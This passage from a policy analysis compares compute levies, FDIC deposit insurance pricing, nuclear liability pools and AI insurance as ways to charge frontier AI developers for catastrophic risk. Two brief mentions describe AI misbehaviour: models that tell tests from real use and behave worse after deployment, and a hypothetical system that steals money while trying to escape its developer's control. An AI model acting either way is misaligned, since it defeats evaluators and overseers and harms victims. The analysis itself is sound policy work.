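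A compute levy could be far larger than any of these taxes. At the €1 million per 10^24 FLOP used in earlier examples, the levy on an H100 running at full speed would be about €31,500 a year, while Virginia's exemption saves about $2,400 once on a $40,000 chip. If the levy depended on where the chips were, developers would have a strong reason to train in another country, and training doesn't need to be near users.

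ITIF's argument is therefore strong against a high levy on compute within one country's borders, but much weaker against a low levy or one that follows the developer wherever it trains. The November 2026 rule also follows the company, applying according to where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting in Malaysia or Norway. An American levy on companies with American parents could work the same way, though a start-up could still choose to found its parent company elsewhere. The United States can also attach conditions to American-designed chips in foreign data centres, a power over supply that most other governments lack.

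### Where to collect the charge

A government could charge a levy on chip sales, on the data centres that run the chips, or on developers for each training run.

| Who pays | Number of payers | Ease of checking | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A handful | High, from sales records | Low, because the charge is the same whatever the chip does |
| Data centre | Five companies own over 70% of AI compute, and many small ones own the rest | Moderate, because the owner has to know its customers | Moderate, because it can depend on the customer and the size of the cluster |
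| Developer, for each run | About a dozen | Low without the developer's cooperation | Highest, though compute is still a rough guide to danger |

The American duty is charged at the first of these points. If an H100 costs $40,000 and runs at half speed for four years, it performs about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a 25% duty comes to roughly $160,000 per 10^24 FLOP. A charge of €1 million per 10^24 FLOP would come to about €63,000 a chip, more than the chip costs. Hospitals and weather services would pay the duty along with frontier developers. Owners of chips already in use would pay nothing on them and would gain as new chips became more expensive.

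Data centres are a better place to find out who is using the compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American rules of January 2026 already require chip makers to show that their buyers run bank-style identity checks on their own customers. The November rule goes further. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can cover a chip already in a foreign data centre if the owner starts renting to a restricted company. The rule also covers data centres whose customers train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts access used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, so BIS expects data centres to distinguish between uses.

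A government could charge the chip maker a levy at the sale, then refund the data centre for the hours it could show the chip had not spent on a very large training run. Most compute goes to other work, so the government would return most of the money. The main advantage is that the owner would have to prove what its chips did. Export law already shifts the burden in a similar way. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The drawback is that data centres would be tempted to lie. At €63,000 a chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have up to €630 million at stake, and inspectors would still have trouble telling what the chips had computed.

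### Why a border charge works for steel and not for AI services

A government could adapt Europe's carbon border charge to AI hardware. Unlike AI services, chips pass through customs, and the American duty shows that officials can charge for them there.

When steel arrives in Rotterdam, the importer declares its weight and the emissions from making it, which can be assigned to that shipment. The compute used to train an AI model is harder to assign to one country, because the model is trained once and can then serve people everywhere. Suppose a developer abroad trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, which would cost it €100 million under the levy, and a tenth of its customers live in the levying country. If that country and nine others each charge the full €100 million, the developer pays €1 billion for one training run. If the country instead charges a tenth, it has to know how many customers the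 developer has worldwide, and the developer could reduce its bill by selling through a reseller in a third country.

Governments can tax foreign digital services, as the EU does by collecting value added tax from foreign companies that sell apps or films to European consumers. This works because the tax depends on the price, which appears in the payment. The payment doesn't show how many FLOP went into the service, so a tax office could learn that number only from the developer or from another government willing to inspect the data centre.

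A charge on sales would also miss much of the risk. Customers in Europe would pay the same charge whether the developer was foreign or European, which would protect European companies from unfair competition. But like a token tax, the charge would miss a foreign laboratory that uses a dangerous model only for its own research, and a model with published weights may have no seller. Carbon border charges have the same gap, since Europe charges nothing for steel that never leaves China, but the charge on each tonne they do cover still gives somebody a reason to emit less.

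A flat fee for access to the EU market would be simpler, because the EU wouldn't need to divide the training compute among countries. The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever their developers trained them, so the EU could require payment before a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP goes on sale. The fee would have to stay well below what the European market is worth to the developer, or the developer would leave.

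## What deposit insurance shows about charging by risk

Deposit insurance charges for risk directly, whereas a levy on chips or FLOPs charges for something officials can count, in the hope that it rises with risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American government agency, repays the customers of a failed bank up to $250,000 each. Banks fund this through regular premiums, and since 1993 banks that look more likely to fail have had to pay more. Christoph's permit scheme would also charge firms according to a rating, so the FDIC's record is useful evidence on how well that works.

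### The fair premium

The simplest fair premium is the expected loss:

premium = probability of failure × loss given failure

Loss given failure is the share of insured deposits that the insurer can't recover by selling the bank's assets. If a bank has a 0.5% chance of failing this year and a loss given failure of 20%, its premium is 0.10% of insured deposits, a calculation that uses no physical unit. A bank with $10 billion in insured deposits owes $10 million. If it makes riskier loans and its chance of failing doubles, it owes $20 million, so its owners pay for the added risk instead of leaving it to the insurer.

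But nobody can observe a probability of failure. The economist Robert Merton found a way round this in 1977, which Pennacchi (2009), in *Deposit Insurance*, uses to compare premiums with expected losses. When a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the shareholders walk away and the insurer covers the gap. It is as if the shareholders held a right to sell the assets to the insurer for the value of the deposits. Traders call such a right a put option, and they have a standard formula for its price. For a one-year guarantee of $1 of deposits, it is

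premium = N(−d₂) − (V/D) × N(−d₁)

d₁ = ln(V/D)/σ + σ/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ

V is the value of the assets, D is the deposits, σ is how much the assets' value typically moves in a year, and N(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

| Assets per $100 of deposits | Typical yearly movement | Fair premium per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 5% | 6 cents |
| $105 | 5% | 45 cents |
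| $110 | 10% | 95 cents |

Risk raises the premium because the shareholders keep the gains and the insurer bears the worst losses. Suppose a bank has $104 of assets for every $100 of deposits and stakes $10 on a coin toss. Its shareholders end up with $14 or nothing, an average of $7, up from $4. The insurer loses $6 half the time, an average loss of $3 that equals the shareholders' gain. An AI developer with a risky model is in a similar position.

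Merton's formula needs a value for the assets. Investors can estimate this for a bank, but no market prices the harm an AI model might do. The premium also depends crucially on when the regulator closes a troubled bank, as Maude and Perraudin (1995) point out in a study of British banks. If officials step in while the assets still exceed the deposits, the insurer may lose little. An AI regulator that could stop a dangerous project early would have less harm to charge for.

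### From one rate to scorecards

For nearly sixty years the law made every bank pay the same rate, nominally 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits for most of that time. Safe banks in effect subsidised risky ones. After the many bank failures of the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge by risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes what followed.

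From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses first, and by their ratings from government examiners, which ran from 1 (best) to 5. Three of the groups serve as examples here. Their failure rates come from data for 1985 to 2000, with banks from before 1993 placed in the groups they would have belonged to.

| Group | Premium per $100, 1993–1995 | Premium per $100, 1996–2006 | Banks that failed within five years |
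|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised, rated 1 or 2 | 23 cents | nothing | 0.77% |
| Adequately capitalised, rated 3 | 29 cents | 10 cents | 5.51% |
| Less than adequately capitalised, rated 4 or 5 | 31 cents | 27 cents | 28.84% |

The examiners ranked the groups correctly by risk, but the premiums hardly reflected the differences between them. Banks in the worst group were 37 times as likely to fail as banks in the best group, but at first paid only 35% more. The FDIC chose this narrow range deliberately. It needed a lot of money from the healthy majority to rebuild its fund, and it feared that a fair premium would cause weak banks to fail.

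In 2007 the FDIC began to use a statistical model to distinguish between banks in the best group. Few banks had failed in the preceding years, so the model predicted whether examiners would downgrade a bank instead of whether it would fail. Hundreds of small banks failed after 2008, and in 2016 the FDIC switched to a model that predicted failure directly. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the new method scored 0.70 at identifying, as of 2006, the banks that would fail over the next three years, while the old one scored 0.35. This comparison is biased toward the new method, because the FDIC had fitted it to those same failures. The old method did much better for 2009, scoring 0.90, but by then the trouble was already plain and a warning would have helped less.

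Too few large banks failed for this approach to work on them. FDIC staff instead ranked large banks by how risky they judged them to be at the end of 2009, placing failed and rescued banks as the riskiest, then looked for measures that would have predicted this ranking three years earlier. Since 2011 each large bank has had a scorecard that combines such measures with examiners' ratings and an estimate of what its failure would cost. The FDIC can also adjust the score by judgement, and banks can object. In one dispute recorded in FDIC (2020), a bank argued that the agency had exaggerated the risk of its bundled corporate loans, but the agency refused to remove the five points it had added to the bank's score.

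Banks seem to respond to the charges. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, studied a change in premiums that reached some American banks earlier than others. Banks with more to gain from becoming safer were more likely to do so, though the price differences also led some banks to look for ways around them.

### The decade when most banks paid nothing

Congress had set the fund's target at 1.25% of insured deposits. Once the fund reached it, in 1995 for most banks and 1996 for savings institutions, the law stopped the FDIC from charging any bank with good capital and good ratings. Over 95% of banks paid nothing until the end of 2006.

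By 2005 more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion of deposits and had never paid a premium. Pennacchi describes how brokerage firms moved hundreds of billions of dollars of their customers' cash into insured accounts. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2004, balances in one type of insured account grew by 16.4% a year, while competing uninsured funds shrank by 3%.

The fund looked healthy throughout, because few banks failed and its investments earned interest. It then fell to 1.01% of insured deposits by June 2008 and 0.40% by December, and was in deficit by the end of 2009. The FDIC had to raise premiums during a recession. In February 2009 it approved a one-off surcharge of 20 cents per $100, then offered to halve it after banks protested.

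The decade in which most banks paid no premiums was only part of the reason the fund ran out. An annual premium of 5 cents per $100 on roughly $3 trillion of insured deposits would have raised about $15 billion over ten years, and the failures after 2008 cost several times that. The decade probably did more damage to incentives, since most banks could take on more risk without paying more. Pennacchi argues that the size of the fund should not affect the premium, because the fund reflects past losses and the premium should reflect future ones. An AI levy that stopped when its fund was full would charge developers nothing in the quiet years when they were building the next generation of models.

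Congress lifted the ban in 2006. Since January 2023, starting rates have run from 5 to 32 cents per $100, and adjustments can take a large bank's rate as low as 2.5 cents or as high as 42, according to FDIC (2024). Banks now pay on roughly their total debts instead of only their deposits. The law sets the fund's minimum at 1.35% of insured deposits, and the FDIC's long-run target is 2%.

The general level of rates still depends on the size of the fund. FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) explains that the agency added 2 cents to every rate because the fund was at risk of missing its minimum by September 2028. In June 2026, with the fund above the minimum, the FDIC proposed removing the 2 cents for small banks, according to the Kansas City Fed, and 1 cent for large ones.

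When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all their depositors, including those above the $250,000 limit. The law requires banks to repay the cost of such a rescue, so the FDIC imposed a special assessment to raise $16.3 billion. It charged each bank 3.36 cents a quarter per $100 of uninsured deposits, excluding the first $5 billion (FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination*). A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid $6.7 million a quarter, regardless of how well it was run. The estimated cost rose to $19.2 billion by March 2024, according to the FDIC, and had fallen to about $16.7 billion by September 2025, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025).

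So the loss was hard to determine even after a failure, and the risk had been hard to see beforehand. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it planned to keep.

### Banks that fail together

Multiplying a bank's chance of failure by the insurer's loss gives a premium that ignores the risk of other banks failing at the same time. Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer (2010), in *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums*, argue that the fair premium must be higher when banks can fail together. Healthy banks bid for the loans and branches of a single failed bank, but when many fail at once, few buyers are left and the insurer has to accept low prices.

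Suppose the insurer loses 20% when a bank fails alone and 40% when others fail with it. If half of this bank's failures would come in a crisis, the average loss is 30% and the premium rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. Acharya and colleagues would raise it further, because governments tend to rescue banks when many are in trouble and close them when only one is. This gives banks a reason to make the same bets as their rivals, and the premium has to be high enough to remove that incentive.

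Pennacchi also argues for charging more because bank failures cluster in recessions, when money is scarce. A car insurer with many customers can predict next year's claims, since one driver's crash doesn't cause another's. If every bank loss came when a dollar was worth twice as much as usual, the premium of 0.10% should be 0.20%. Merton's option price allows for this, unlike the simple multiplication. Few if any countries charge for this added risk, according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, and banks may therefore herd into investments that fail in the same recession.

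AI developers buy the same chips, copy each other's published methods and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. A flaw in a common training method could appear in several models within months. A fee based on each developer's own score wouldn't account for this shared risk, and an insurer couldn't spread the risk across ten developers as it can, up to a point, across thousands of banks. But a surcharge for common methods could lead a developer to drop a good safety technique because its rivals also use it.

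### Banks that set their own risk weights

Bank capital rules also use a multiplier much like Christoph's. A bank must fund part of each loan with its owners' money, called capital. The basic amount is 8% of the loan times a risk weight, so a €1 million loan needs €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100% and €40,000 at 50%. Capital is expensive, so banks want low weights. The international Basel II rules, which Germany applied from 2007, let large banks calculate the weights with their own models once supervisors had approved the models.

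Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, which allowed a comparison with loans still under the fixed weights. Default rates on the loans under the banks' own models exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. These loans had lower risk weights but defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks knew the loans were riskier than the models' estimates implied.

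The financial crisis began soon after the switch, and estimates from calm years would have looked too low in any case. But the banks' estimates didn't fall short in the same way for loans whose capital requirements didn't depend on them. Supervisors' approval did not prevent the problem. Large banks gained because they could lend more with the same capital, and they took business from smaller banks that had no models.

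The FDIC avoided one version of this problem in its 2007 formula. It left out the money that banks set aside for bad loans, because a charge on that money would have rewarded banks for setting aside too little. An AI regulator should likewise avoid raising a developer's multiplier for reporting incidents or finding flaws in its own models.

### Rating an AI developer

In the earlier example of Christoph's scheme, the difference between multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 was worth €70 million to a developer. A developer that ran its own safety evaluations would have the same temptation as the German banks, and an evaluator that the developer chose and paid would have it to a lesser degree. The FDIC declined to use private credit ratings in 1992, partly because of worries about the rating firms' incentives. It adopted them for large banks in 2007, but in 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop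 relying on them. AI evaluators should work for the regulator, or at least be chosen by it.

They would still have very little data. The FDIC could check its groups because it had thousands of banks and many failures. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster and five others each have a 0.1% chance. The first disaster would take about 18 years on average, and that single case would barely show which developers were more dangerous.

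The regulator could use lesser events as a proxy, such as stolen model weights, successful break-ins by hired testers, or drills in which staff fail to shut a system down. The FDIC's downgrade model also relied on a proxy, and it was a poor guide before the crisis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some models can tell a test from real use, so a developer could earn a low multiplier with a model that behaves worse once customers have it.

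The method the FDIC used for large banks transfers best to AI. Experts rank the firms, and officials look for measurable signs that match the ranking. But the FDIC had some failed and rescued banks to put at the bottom, and an AI ranking would have no comparable cases to calibrate it against. Experts might put ten developers in a sensible order, but they couldn't tell from the ranking whether the worst was twice or a thousand times as dangerous as the best.

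A discount for preparation needs less guesswork than a charge based on risk. The FDIC proposed in June 2026 to cut a large bank's rate by up to 1 cent per $100 if the bank made itself easier to wind up after a failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Inspectors can likewise watch an AI developer practise shutting down a model and cutting off its customers, without estimating how likely a real shutdown is.

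The FDIC undercharges weak banks because a bank that can't pay its premium may fail and cause the loss the premium was meant to cover. This reason applies less to AI, because a developer that can't pay its fee stops training. The regulator may accept that, unless the developer cuts its safety staff first or sells its models to someone less careful.

Politics would narrow the range of fees. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without being accused of unfairness. The FDIC keeps its ratings confidential, which is possible because it rates thousands of banks. With five large AI developers, rivals and journalists would soon work out who had the worst score.

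### A fee that pays for supervision

Despite its long record, the FDIC has not managed to set fair premiums. *Deposit Insurance is Not Fair*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, estimates that past rates missed the fair rate by more than 3 cents per $100 on average, when the average rate was below 7 cents. The paper's fair rate is also an estimate, so the true error may be larger or smaller. An AI fee, set without such a record, would be much less accurate.

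A fee can still be useful if it covers the cost of supervision, which an agency can measure. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, is funded by fees from those banks. The fees rise with a bank's size. An examiners' rating of 3 raises a bank's fee by half, and a rating of 4 or 5 doubles it, because troubled banks take up more of the examiners' time.

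Suppose an AI inspectorate costs €100 million a year and supervises ten developers of similar size, two of them with poor ratings. If those two pay twice as much as the others, they owe €16.7 million each and the other eight owe €8.3 million each. Nobody has to estimate the chance or cost of a catastrophe to set these fees. The inspectors' budget wouldn't shrink when the price of permits fell, as it could under Christoph's scheme. But an extra €8.3 million would hardly change what a developer worth hundreds of billions decides to train, so any effect on safety would have to come from the inspectors and their power to stop a training run.

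The inspectors would also depend on fees from the firms they inspect. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15% of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, before it collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Banks could also change supervisors by changing their type of licence. Congress abolished the office in 2010. With ten developers, each would supply a tenth of the inspectorate's budget on average, and the largest would supply more. The law would have to fix the fees in advance, give developers no choice of supervisor, and let the treasury replace the lost fees if a developer moved abroad or shut down.

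## What nuclear liability pools show about sharing catastrophic losses

In some ways, nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than banking does. Few companies run reactors, and severe accidents are rare but can cost more than the responsible company is worth. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares several industries, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it notes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

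### Who pays after a reactor accident

The US Congress set the rules for liability in reactor accidents in advance, with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The reactor's owner is liable for all the damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it gives up most of its legal defences. In return, the act limits how much the owner can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the money would be raised.

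Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller. The pool's *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this coverage in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

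If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the rest equally per reactor, whoever caused the accident. These payments are called retrospective premiums because nobody owes them until an accident happens. An accident that did $2 billion of damage would cost owners about $15.8 million per reactor. Owners can owe at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims use up all the other funds.

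| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance at the site | | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Limit on liability | | about $16.3 billion |

Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. Congress has promised to consider further relief for losses above the limit, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

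### The limits and the cost of real accidents

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to the largest claims so far. Insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available. No accident has triggered the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly owners would pay them.

The largest cost of the Three Mile Island accident was cleaning up the reactor, at about $1 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act doesn't cover damage to the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the reactor owners, sells it.

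The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has caused over $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. It involved three reactors. In the United States, each would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums, so the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, about half the damage.

Limits elsewhere are much lower. For the Paris Convention, which mostly covers western Europe, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. Taxpayers therefore provide more than half of the €1.5 billion total. Another treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, would add only about $57 million after an American accident.

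Japanese law sets no limit on what a reactor owner owes for an accident, but the government still had to help pay victims after Fukushima. Even when liability is unlimited, victims can collect only what the company's assets and any state aid will cover.

### What the limit is worth to reactor owners

The liability limit subsidizes reactor owners by saving them from buying insurance against the worst accidents. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office defined this subsidy as the premium for full cover minus the premium for cover up to the limit. Since nobody sells full cover, economists have to estimate its price.

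Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the limit on liability subsidized each reactor by $60 million per year before 1982, when the limit was $560 million. They used what insurers charged for the first $160 million of coverage and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then fitted a smooth curve to estimate the chance of losses in between. Heyes and Liston‐Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy four- to tenfold. That would reduce the $60 million to between $6 million and $15 million.

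The Congressional Budget Office estimated an even smaller subsidy, under 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. If a large reactor produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year at $70 each, that is less than about $5.5 million a year. By 2008 the liability limit was about $10 billion, which left much less uninsured damage to subsidise.

The estimates also depend on guesses about losses nobody has seen. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident costing more than $160 million, and the worst possible accident costs $100 billion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time that loss doubles, the expected damage above $16 billion is about $29,000 a year. If the chance falls by only 29% with each doubling, the expected damage is about $480,000 a year, which makes the subsidy about 16 times as large. It is hard to tell from records of small accidents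 which case is closer to the truth.

Insurers have sometimes estimated risk better than governments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The leading official study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

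### Reactor owners who inspect each other

Shared premiums give each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. In a $10 billion accident, private insurance would pay $500 million and the owners about $100 million per reactor. An inspection programme that removed a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of such an accident would save the owners, on average, $100,000 a year per reactor, or $9.5 million for all 95. The owners should therefore be willing to pay for it together, though hardly any would pay for it alone.

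After Three Mile Island, nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares what the best-run ones do. INPO gets owners to improve mainly by embarrassing them in front of other owners. But owners must also belong to INPO to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

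INPO can be harsh. In one case, after managers ignored its warnings, it shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout calls American nuclear power an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

The shared premiums probably deserve little of the credit. Congress added them in 1975, but the owners created INPO only after an accident had frightened the public and the regulators. Trout points out this delay, and gives much of the credit to the industry's shared reputation and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The premiums also don't charge careless owners more than careful ones. The risk of losing its own plant in an accident gives an owner a stronger reason to be careful.

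Five AI developers sharing a loss would each bear a fifth of it instead of a ninety-fifth, so they should have a much stronger reason to watch one another. But reactor owners can share operating methods without giving away much of their business, while an AI developer's methods are what its rivals most want. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors whom every developer trusted to keep its secrets.

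### When a firm can't pay for the harm

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem. A court can order a company to pay for any amount of damage, but the company can lose only what it has. It therefore has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion and its work has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $1 billion in expected harm a year. It would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer won't buy it.

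A levy paid in advance avoids this. The developer can't pay $1 trillion after a disaster, but it may well be able to pay $2 billion a year before one. If the measure halves the levy, the developer saves $1 billion a year, so it buys the measure. Mandatory insurance can create the same incentive through its premiums.

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, but a loss that size would bankrupt many start-ups. In 2025, it was unclear whether OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, could pay it.

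Trout concludes that the judgment-proof problem isn't the main reason AI developers take too little care, and puts more weight on competition for customers and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but even the richest developers might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

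### A Price-Anderson scheme for AI

Trout proposed an AI version of the nuclear scheme in the 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

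The cap is meant to keep insurance affordable. Trout mentions $200 billion as a point beyond which raising the cap would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. If private insurers paid $20 billion of a $200 billion loss, five developers sharing the remaining $180 billion equally would owe $36 billion each.

His 2025 article proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes, leaving ordinary accidents to the market. It would also bar developers from insuring themselves through wholly owned insurers. He hopes this would push the largest developers into a single mutual insurer, like the one reactor owners have in NEIL. A mutual could inspect its members and would pool money for safety research that no developer has enough reason to fund alone. But its members would vote on its board, so it might be reluctant to offend the largest of them.

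### Government as the insurer

Some disasters are too big for any pool. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge each a fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on effective compute, which accounts for better training methods. Officials would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely they are.

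The survey pays people for answers that are more common than respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose 40% of the experts say that a run of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but on average the experts expected 25% to say so. Anyone who gave that answer scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The other 60%, whose answer was less common than predicted, score −0.22.

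Under certain conditions, honesty is each expert's best strategy if enough others are honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. However, the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if the experts all share a mistaken belief, it will pay them for reporting it.

Some of the money would go to safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. If five developers each gave a project $1 million, matching funds would raise its total to $25 million, which is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $5 million from one developer would get no match.

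American officials once charged reactor owners for government cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout notes that this gave owners no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same weakness. The survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards so that developers with better ones could be charged less.

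### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would leave the job to the courts. If an accident suggests that a much larger disaster nearly happened, a court would add punitive damages to the compensation to account for the risk of that disaster, which no one could have sued over. Suppose an AI system steals $10 million while trying to escape its developer's control, and a court decides that one such incident in 1,000 would lead to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer would pay far more than the $10 million its victims lost.

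This approach requires no estimate of risk before training, and only developers that have had an accident pay. Trout objects that American courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so may violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary widely, so developers might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which are the best evidence of danger a regulator is likely to get.

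### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can transfer part of their risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money at the start and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is already there, victims don't depend on anyone's ability to pay later.

Some researchers hope to use the price of such bonds to estimate the probability of an AI disaster. Every attempt to set a levy has lacked this number. If investors accepted 7% a year above a safe rate for the risk of losing everything, they would presumably think the yearly chance of a disaster was below 7%, because part of the 7% would pay them for bearing an unfamiliar risk. The price would therefore give only a rough upper limit.

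Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that catastrophe bonds can replace inspections and safety standards, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Investors would also need a costly risk assessment before buying. Even in cyber insurance, where insurers have had many more losses to learn from than in AI, catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market.

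### What private insurers cover in 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers bear today comes from ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover and haven't charged for it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their customers manage AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses say they have mature rules for controlling autonomous AI agents.

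Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Others, including Munich Re and several start-ups, sell AI cover, but for small and medium-sized accidents such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Trout wrote in 2025 that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures, and that their limits per claim are far too low to cover a catastrophe.

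Trout and colleagues think that a company could get billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. But for now they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout's employer sells this insurance, which makes the advice to exclude such losses more convincing.

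*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the usual tests of insurability, including whether losses happen by chance, whether their size is limited, and whether there is a premium both sides can accept. A catastrophe that someone deliberately causes with a stolen model would probably fail the first two.

Silent cover, where a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, can disappear quickly. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Some construction projects stopped because banks required insurance that nobody would sell, and the federal government had to promise to share future losses before insurers offered terrorism cover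 again.

### Sharing a loss among a few developers

An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one to share a loss among.

| Loss to share | Each of 95 reactors | Each of 10 developers | Each of 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $158 million | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $200 billion | $2.1 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10.5 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

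The largest developers could probably pay the $3 billion, but the bigger bills would come due after a serious disaster, when governments might stop all frontier training and investors might pull out. Developers that had done nothing wrong could then suddenly be unable to pay. Japan similarly shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima. Several developers might also cause losses at the same time, as banks do in a recession.

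An AI pool should therefore collect money before an accident rather than rely on retrospective premiums. But if five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, the fund would take 40 years to reach $200 billion, before interest. Until then, the government would have to promise to cover the rest, and it should charge for that promise.

The pool would also need a way to decide when to pay. Instruments can detect a release of radiation and show roughly where it went, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity should have. If criminals used three companies' models to attack a power grid, each company could argue that the others' models had caused the damage.

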